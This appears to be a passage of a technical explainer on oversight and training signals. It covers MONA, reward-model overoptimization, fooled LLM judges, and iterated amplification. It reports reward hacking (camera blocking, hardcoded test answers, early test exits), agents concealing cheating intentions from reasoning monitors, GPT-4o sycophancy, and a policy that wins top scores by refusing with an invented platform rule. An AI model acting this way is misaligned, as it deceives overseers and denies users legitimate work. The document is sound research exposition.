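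To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues computed the values of a policy that pushes in one box and stops. With these values as approval, one-step training produced the intended behavior, while training that looked further ahead produced agents that blocked the camera. When they repeated the test with a neural network policy trained by PPO, MONA produced the intended behavior, and two of the three ordinary runs produced the hack. MONA also removed the hack when training started from a policy that always used it, so its benefit doesn't come only from keeping the agent from trying the hack.

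In the same environment, the researchers tested inaccurate foresight by adding random noise to the approval. More noise made the one-step agent less reliable. Letting the agent also optimize its rewards over the next few steps made up for some of this. Even with heavy noise, it did the task well without hacking over a range of horizons. Without any approval, the one-step agent was too short-sighted to do the task. When the researchers made the hack more complicated by requiring more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons became safe. Developers who don't know the hack in advance would have to guess how long a horizon is safe.

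### When MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning

MONA coincides with ordinary RL when its approval equals the future value that ordinary RL would learn. Let $V^*$ be the highest value that any policy can achieve under the reward $r$, and set

$$r^A(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big].$$

The sum of reward and approval is then the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$, and choosing the action with the highest sum gives an optimal policy. Farquhar and colleagues prove this to show that MONA can in principle solve any task. But the policy is optimal only for the reward as written. In Camera Dropbox, that reward gives points for both boxes, so approval based on its $V^*$ would favor blocking the camera as a first move, and MONA would learn to do it. The experiments avoided this by deriving the approval from a corrected reward that subtracts a point for each extra box, so they show what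 MONA can do with a good overseer but leave open how to get one.

If approval keeps tracking the current policy's value, training also reverts to ordinary RL. Each round picks the best actions according to the latest forecast and then updates the forecast. This standard procedure converges on the optimal policy. If approval instead uses the fixed value of an expert's policy, training makes only one round of improvement. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA then does at least as well as the expert, as measured by the reward.

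Approval computed from observed outcomes has the same problem, even if nobody means to estimate a value function. If the agent finishes the task in the real environment and the overseer uses the later rewards as the approval, each step receives the ordinary return. Farquhar and colleagues describe methods between this extreme and a pure forecast, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Hacks that it can reward |
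|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves | Very few, but also no plan that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Those whose first step misleads the overseer |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | Those that the forecaster foresees but the overseer doesn't understand |
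| The overseer finishes the task, in reality or in a simulator, and uses the result | Those that the agent can lead the overseer to complete unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any that work in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | All those that ordinary RL rewards |

Basing approval on outcomes can bring the hack back, even when training is still myopic. In one experiment on the loan task, a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the researchers used the resulting reward as the approval for the summary. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its own future version, but it learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy, and the forbidden characteristic affected the decisions again.

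An overseer's forecast can also make the training signal depend on outcomes. Richard Ngo raised this objection to myopic training in a 2020 essay, which Filan discussed with Lindner. For example, an overseer might read the first paragraph of a book by an AI system, imagine the finished book selling well and approve, without realizing that the book will sell because it is skillful propaganda. Lindner agreed that the harmful plan could earn the highest approval, but he thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps of such plans usually look odd or pointless to people.

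Filan replied that approval could also lead there gradually. In his deliberately unrealistic example, an AI system develops chemicals, and one of them would make the overseer feel good and judge less clearly. The overseer foresees being pleased with the result and approves, so training favors slightly stronger versions. Lindner had no argument against this case, which he described as the outcome leaking into the approval.

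An overseer will reward a step toward a hack if they foresee the payoff but not the bad method. If they don't foresee the payoff, they have no reason to reward the step, and if they foresee both, they will reject it. Lindner considers this combination of foreseeing the payoff but not the method rare for a person who thinks a plan through. Filan's counterexample is an AI system that sets up a company or another optimizing process, whose success may be much easier to predict than its methods. Making the overseer better at predicting payoffs can therefore make MONA less safe if their understanding of methods doesn't improve as well.

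### Learned approval

In practice, nobody has a perfect value function for the intended behavior, so the approval would often come from a trained model. Heath (2026) repackaged the published code and tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He trained two simple classifiers to predict, from a position and a move, how likely the agent was to behave as intended and how likely it was to hack. He used the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

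| Training | Reward hacking (%) | Intended behavior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The first two rows come from result files that the original team released. Heath confirmed the contrast in those files but didn't repeat the full neural network training. The last row comes from his own run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Most of his settings had only one run.

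The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it usually failed at the task as well. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. With longer training, it might have learned the task, the hack or neither. His classifiers also needed examples in which someone had already identified the hack, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that an overseer can't recognize. So we don't yet know whether a learned overseer can keep both the safety and the performance of exact approval.

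### Objections and replies

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed each test's input and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty on program length. Flattering a user in one reply is also a single-step hack. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a post also titled *MONA*, argue that single steps are easier to evaluate and usually do less damage, so turning a multi-step problem into a single-step one is progress. Developers can choose the step size, and Lindner suggests the longest step in which the system couldn't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. Amplification and debate could help the overseer judge longer steps.

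A reader of the post worried that the agent would learn to impress the overseer without doing anything useful. Rohin Shah answered with an example about booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then see that the agent was on the wrong page and approve going back. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which he considers a small and safe exception to the ban on using outcomes. His answer works for mistakes that soon become visible, but an overseer with a lasting bias would approve the same kind of bad step every time.

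Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary RL almost by definition. They cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have rewarded it in advance. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the loss in performance may be smaller than this example suggests, because experts took the move seriously once they saw it, and looking ten moves ahead often makes a strange move understandable. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's value judgments to see how far it would surpass the amateur.

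In the programming task, lower measured reward went along with better programs, but the researchers had deliberately made the reward misleading. Where the reward is accurate, as in Go, lower reward means worse performance. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. Lindner notes that RLHF, as developers usually practice it, is already close to MONA because it optimizes one response at a time. The choice between the two methods matters mainly for agents that take many steps before anyone scores the result.

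Lindner argues that an overseer who can judge every action may still benefit from an agent that proposes them, because people can often recognize a good idea that they wouldn't have had, such as a student's research proposal. Swamy and colleagues used the same gap between judging and producing to explain the benefit of reward models. Shah adds that MONA improved on the untrained model's true performance in both language-model tasks. In the loan task, the same model served as agent and monitor, so the gain didn't come from a more capable overseer, but part of the reward came from the correct loan decisions rather than the overseer's judgment. In the programming task, the agent had instructions to perform badly and the judge didn't, which gave the judge an advantage. The experiments compared MONA only with ordinary RL, not with an overseer that picks the actions itself, so they can't show how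 much the trained agent adds.

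## What happens when a system is optimized hard against a learned evaluator?

Training against a learned evaluator usually improves answers at first, because better answers tend to get higher scores. Later, more and more of the gain in score comes from the evaluator's mistakes, so the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers levels off or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this overoptimization and treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

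### Why selection favors errors

The simplest way to optimize against an evaluator involves no training. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality $X$ plus an unrelated error $Z$, and both follow a normal distribution. An answer can come out on top because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and usually both are partly true. For an answer with score $\hat x$, Gao and colleagues give the expected quality as

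$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and error both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, on average half of the winner's score comes from quality and half from error. The winner's quality still rises with $n$, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall in quality.

A rare but large error in the evaluator can make hard optimization fail. Suppose a second evaluator scores almost every answer correctly, but one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that earns it a score of 10, although its true quality is 0, which is average.

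| Answers to choose from | Normal error: score | Normal error: quality | Rare error: score | Rare error: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.51 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The second evaluator is better for choosing among up to 100 answers. With 10,000 answers it is useless, because at least one of them almost certainly contains the phrase. A developer who checked this evaluator on 100 random answers would have a 90% chance of missing the problem.

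### The over-optimization curves

Measuring the effect with human raters would take many judgments, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the humans. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

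With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point, two formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects the early gain, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Their values differ between the two methods. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n would peak at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, then fall back to zero when $d$ is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, then found that it also held for $n$ up to 60,000.

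Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could be optimized further before quality fell. Training proxies on more comparisons also led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large proxies did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

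Since normally distributed noise can't make quality fall, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula fit well, and correcting for length didn't remove the decline.

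Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, and even the best of $2M$ random answers is only so much better than average. If true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

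$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When data is the limit, squaring the number of comparisons raises this ceiling by only about 40%. Developers should therefore let the policy move further from its starting point as they collect more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount.

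Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest proxy). A plain $\log M$ fit that proxy almost as well (0.990), but tests on larger proxies favored the square root. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the formula remains untested on a policy that changes during training.

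### Why a KL penalty may not help

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

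A policy could behave exactly like the starting model, except that in a fraction $10/t$ of cases it gives an answer that scores above $t$ only because of a scoring error. This raises the average score by about 10 or more, whatever $t$ is. The KL penalty depends on how rare such answers were under the starting model.

| Starting model's chance of a score above $t$ | KL divergence for $t$ = 1,000 | KL divergence for $t$ = 1,000,000 |
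|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can earn the extra 10 points with almost no penalty by exploiting ever larger errors ever less often, while its answers are otherwise no better than before. With the light tail, the same gain always incurs a penalty of about 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then gradually weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

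In tests of two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, the scores of sampled text mostly looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense also found nothing worth exploiting. Using its best result 1% of the time would add 0.026 to the average score, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

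If reward models are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a reward model's errors and the quality of answers aren't independent, because features that earn undeserved points, such as padding, also make answers worse. A bounded score, such as a grade from 0 to 9, rules out the catastrophic case because no error can be arbitrarily large, but a policy can still learn to get 9s for answers that don't deserve them.

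### Judges that reason can be fooled too

Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once models could actively manipulate their evaluators. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a team from Yale and Meta, observed something close to this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores, using about 164,000 examples. Non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while reasoning judges first wrote an analysis, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's analyses. The researchers then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

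With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the collapse, and none of the four KL penalty strengths tried with the largest judge prevented it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose along with the training score, and the gold score rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps.

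Although the reasoning judges had solved the problem by the measure that Gao and colleagues introduced, Liu and colleagues read the most successful policy's answers and found that it had learned to trick the gold judge as well. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. The policy refused, claiming that platform rules forbade writing text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule banning exactly this request. The gold judge gave it a 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples that Liu and colleagues inspected.

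The judge already had instructions to treat text crafted to win a high score as very poor, and rewriting them to target this pattern didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, where GPT-4.1 compares answers with those of a reference model, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, while Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. High win rates on such benchmarks, like those reported for DVPO and URPO, are therefore weak evidence unless someone also reads the answers.

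A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict how well it would work in training. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Rubrics written by the gold judge raised the larger judge's agreement to 89.7, but policies still exploited it in ways the gold judge detected.

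Learning from the gold judge's analyses seems to have prevented the usual collapse. A reasoning judge trained only on the gold judge's scores reached an agreement of 85.1, but the policies trained against it still collapsed. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training a good judge. Alternatively, the small judges may have copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its skills, so that a trick that worked on one also worked on the other.

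### More convincing errors

In mathematics, an answer key can show whether a judge has been fooled. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer grade-school problems and judge their own answers without a key, then trained them with DPO to prefer the answers they had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the models answer in a short format without working through the problem first. A separate program checked every answer against the key, but training did not use the key.

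After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, the acceptance rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the self-judging caused the problem. The new wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

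Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge then overstates accuracy by

$$(1 - a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1 - a.$$

This limit follows from arithmetic, since a judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers. At the policy's initial accuracy of 21%, the judge could overstate accuracy by at most 79 points, and the overstatement after training was 73.5 points. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84% and the overstatement after training was only 8.6 points. Training against a judge is therefore riskiest on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where developers most want it to improve.

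The effect also appears without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and submit the one it judged best. Going from one candidate to 16 raised the share of submitted programs that worked only from 27% to 29%, but the judge's overestimate of that share grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

These experiments used small models, and the main one artificially suppressed reasoning. Exploitation also wasn't inevitable. In a repeat with Google's Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

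### A deployed case

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behavior.

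The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. OpenAI's account doesn't measure how much each change in the update contributed to the sycophancy.

Even a reward model that predicted users' ratings perfectly would have had this problem, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an honest one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this gap between what raters choose and what they really want.

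### Fixed checks are exploited too

Replacing the judge with a fixed check removes errors of judgment but not reward hacking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes an agent from 2016 that earned a high score in a racing game without finishing the course. In the MONA experiments, some programs listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that a coding agent learned during training to make a program exit before all its tests had run.

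Still, developers can usually fix a loophole in a test program once they find it, whereas nobody can read through a neural network's judgments the way they can read a test program's code.

### Using several judges

One remedy is to accept an answer only if several different judges approve it. If three judges each accepted half of the wrong answers, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one wrong answer in eight would pass. Zhou tested this with judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. After the policy had trained against its own verdicts alone, 55% of its wrong answers still passed all three judges. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, 47% would have passed, so the rate was high mainly because each judge individually accepted so many wrong answers.

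Training against all three judges at once raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in training accepted 85% of them, up from 56%. Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. In this model, any rule that combines the judges' votes also rewards plausibility, unless it sometimes counts a judge's approval against an answer. Zhou notes that earlier studies found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles may help more when the judges make different kinds of mistakes.

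### Refreshing the evaluator

Christiano and colleagues kept their reward model up to date by collecting new comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the final gold score becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

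The gain over a single stage is $\beta d \log k$, so each doubling of the number of stages, $k$, adds the same amount. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it. The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage, and the result can't hold for arbitrarily many stages. New comparisons also don't correct errors that raters make consistently, such as when users favor flattery.

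Rewriting an AI judge's instructions takes fewer resources than collecting new data, but the revised judge can fail in the same way as the original. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated improvement loop whose score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because it learned to imitate the wording the judge favored. The researchers also spent six rounds refining another judge against expert ratings of 54 code repositories. The refined judge fit the ten cases they had used for tuning but didn't match human judgment in general.

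### Limiting what the grader sees

A grader that reads a model's private reasoning can penalize plans to cheat, but training also rewards the model for hiding them. Baker and colleagues penalized their agent whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Under strong optimization, the agent learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the MONA loan experiment.

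This is a reason to show the grader only the answer and leave the reasoning to a monitor whose findings don't affect the reward. The reasoning then remains more useful as evidence, but the grader can't penalize cheating that appears only in the reasoning.

The answer being graded can also mislead a judge. When Zhou told a judge to solve each problem itself and then check the answer it had been given, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two cut this to 1.2%, even though the given answer stayed in view. Hiding the given answer until the judge had finished its own worked about as well. When Zhou used this stricter judge as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds of training.

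If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the one it is checking, it can accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it can't be applied directly to essays or advice.

Having a judge solve the problem first also has the drawbacks that led Xu and colleagues to avoid it. On Zhou's coding problems, committing to a solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 to 23 points, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method therefore works only when the judge can solve the task unaided. Otherwise, the judge needs outside help, such as amplification or debate.

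## How does amplification produce a training signal?

A judge that can't check an answer alone may be able to do so with help. In *amplification*, a person or model answers a hard question by asking copies of the model being trained easier subquestions. The combined answer is usually better than the model's quick answer, so it can serve as a training target. *Distillation* then trains the model to reach the same result in a single call. In each later round, the improved model helps answer harder questions.

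### The loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call this method iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They write $H$ for a human expert, $X$ for the model and $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the expert working with copies of the model. To answer a question $Q$, the expert asks $X$ a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then writes a final answer $A$. Training then makes $X$ more likely to answer $Q$ with $A$.

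In the earlier example, the task is to find the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026. Suppose the expert can multiply two-digit numbers but loses track in long calculations, and $X$ starts out unable to compute any powers. The expert knows that 7 to the power 1 is 07, and $X$ learns this. The expert can then get any higher power from the one with half the exponent, rounded down, by squaring it and multiplying by 7 once more if the exponent is odd. If $X$ can handle exponents up to $n$, the expert can use $X$ to handle exponents up to $2n + 1$, and $X$ then learns from those answers. The limit therefore grows from 1 to 3, 7 and 15, and passes 2026 after ten rounds. To answer the original question, the expert asks $X$ for the last two digits of 7 to the power 1013, gets 07, squares it and writes 49. The process needs no answer key, and the expert never does more than two multiplications at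 a time.

The expert's way of splitting questions and combining answers takes the place of a reward function. To compare two designs for a transit system, the expert might ask subquestions about cost, usefulness and risk. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much disruption is acceptable, and $X$ is supposed to learn these judgments along with the facts.

An expert can't answer millions of questions, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict the expert's subquestions and final answers. This model replaces the expert in generating most of the training data. It needs far fewer examples than $X$ because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. $X$ answers in one call and may use a completely different method from the expert's.

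### Imitation and approval

There are two ways to train on the amplified system:

$$\text{Imitation:}\quad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \text{Amplify}^H(X)}\big[\log X_\theta(A \mid Q)\big]$$

$$\text{Approval:}\quad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim X_\theta}\big[r_{\text{Amplify}^H(X)}(Q, A)\big]$$

With imitation, the expert and the copies write an answer, and $X$ learns to reproduce it. With approval, $X$ writes the answer, the expert and the copies score it, and reinforcement learning trains $X$ to score higher.

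Suppose the question is which two primes multiply to 8,633. If the model is trained to imitate the expert's answer, the expert needs a way to find the primes, such as having the copies try all 24 primes up to 89. If the model is trained on the expert's approval instead, the expert only has to multiply 89 by 97 to check the model's answer. Approval can therefore train a model to give answers that the amplified system could recognize as correct but not find. Swamy and colleagues describe this gap between judging and producing answers.

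The drawback is that $X$ can exploit the amplified judge's errors, just as it can exploit those of any other learned evaluator. The judge's helpers are copies of the same model, so training has also rewarded them for answers that a judge scores highly. Training by imitation makes a misleading answer likely only if the amplified system would write it.

In practice, training by imitation and training by reward overlap. Scoring $X$'s answer by its similarity to one the expert has already written is close to imitation. An expert who asks $X$ for a thousand proposals and keeps the most convincing one is doing best-of-n sampling, and imitating the result copies any errors that this selection favors. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but expected that many important applications would learn a reward function from the amplified system.

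### HCH

The imitation version has a definite ideal limit. Suppose $X$ copies the amplified answers perfectly in every round. It first answers like the expert alone, then like an expert whose helpers are experts, then like an expert whose helpers have helpers of their own. If everyone asks three subquestions, a tree with ten levels of helpers stands for 88,573 people. *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH", is this tree with no limit on its depth:

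$$\text{HCH}(Q) = H\text{'s answer to } Q \text{ when } H \text{ can ask HCH any subquestion.}$$

HCH is a model $X$ that amplification no longer changes, so $X = \text{Amplify}^H(X)$. This equation alone doesn't identify HCH, because every model would satisfy it if the expert always repeated the helper's answer. The answers are meaningful only if the subquestions eventually become simple enough for a person to answer unaided.

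HCH is appealing because people can reason about what perfect training would produce, which is a huge group of people who each have the expert's motives and work briefly. The approval version can't be described this way because its best policy depends on which answers the judge overrates. In HCH, however, a persuasive bad argument could spread from one person in the tree to the rest, and groups of well-meaning people sometimes do things that no member would choose. Limiting everyone to short messages reduces that danger but makes complicated subjects harder to handle. Real training also never copies perfectly, so HCH describes the target of training rather than an actual model.

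### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero trained itself to play Go in a similar loop. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network that takes the board position as input and outputs a *move prior* $\mathbf{p}$, which gives each move a probability, and a value $v$, which predicts the result of the game.

Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Every simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

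$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

where $P$ is the move's prior probability, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it and $Q$ is the average value of the positions found after it. The search begins with moves that the prior favors and shifts toward those that turn out well. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path. The number of visits to each move then determines the search's own move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.

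Training minimizes

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error between the value and the game's result $z$, as in AlphaZero. The second pulls the prior toward the search's probabilities, and the third keeps the network's weights small. The second term is distillation by imitation, since it trains the prior to pick the search's moves without the slow search. This recovers only part of the search's benefit. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move with the highest prior probability and 5,185 when it used the search, and a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

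Paul Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, compares $X$ to AlphaGo Zero's move prior and the amplified system to its tree search. In both cases, a fast model is trained to match a slower procedure that keeps improving because it uses the model. This comparison is accurate, but Christiano also describes the amplification step as tree search plus "a rollout to see who wins". A rollout is a quick simulated game from some position to the end. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used rollouts, but AlphaGo Zero's search evaluates positions with $v$ instead. The winner of each self-play game affects training through the term $(z - v)^2$, so the outside check on AlphaGo Zero comes from training the value, not from the search.

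Iterated amplification has no equivalent of that term. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that in Go someone eventually wins, which keeps the prior tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments. Another reader suggested that amplification is also grounded, because people sometimes answer without help. Those answers do anchor the training data, but a person with useless helpers may still produce nothing worth learning, whereas a game of Go produces a winner even when both players move at random.

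The difference also affects how the two systems recover from errors. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) notes that if the network overrates a bad position, the search will steer toward it. Play from that position then shows that the forecasts were wrong, and training corrects them. Distillation loses some quality in every round, and the loop works because search and correction restore more than was lost. AlexMennen concludes that distillation in iterated amplification doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the next amplification fixes its errors. However, someone has to notice those errors in amplification, while in Go the final result exposes even errors that no player understands.

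### Early experiments

The first tests of these ideas are now mostly of historical interest, because they used small networks or models that could process only a few pages of text at a time. Christiano and colleagues used five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human expert.

| Task | Typical question | Questions the program split |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is a card after $k$ repeats of the same shuffle? | 7,000 |
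| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to this group of connected points? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries matching a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |

In the shuffling task, the program found the result of $2k$ shuffles by using $X$ to find the result of $k$ shuffles, then using $X$ again to apply $k$ more. For shortest paths, it used $X$ to find a good first step, sometimes generated a random alternative, and used $X$ to estimate which was closer to the goal. If the answers contradicted each other, the program could return a question mark instead of a guess.

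$X$ learned all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps than a model trained on correct answers. Each question took about twice as much computation. Training on correct answers used tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only demonstrations of splitting, between 6,000 and 24,000 per task (see the table).

The program always got true answers to the simplest questions, such as where one shuffle sends a card. These facts grounded the loop, much as the winner of each game does in Go. The researchers chose tasks with a known way to split them, and they acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split real tasks. The experiments show that the loop can be stable without an answer key if the splitting is sound and the basic facts are reliable.

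*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a version of amplification based on approval, called *recursive reward modeling*. A user trains an agent with an ordinary reward model, and that agent helps the user evaluate a second, more capable agent, which in turn helps the user evaluate a third. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, the user might have assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each assistant's task is narrower than writing a novel, so it should be easier to supervise.

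The assistants have to cover every important aspect of the work, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Under the proposal, one agent could divide up the evaluation and another could look for gaps. Whether small mistakes by the early agents grow into large ones later is left open in the proposal.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a version of this at OpenAI with GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at once, on books that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into short passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained. Human raters compared summaries at each level, and the researchers used these comparisons to train the model with RLHF. Each comparison would have been more than 50 times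 as expensive if raters had needed to read whole books.

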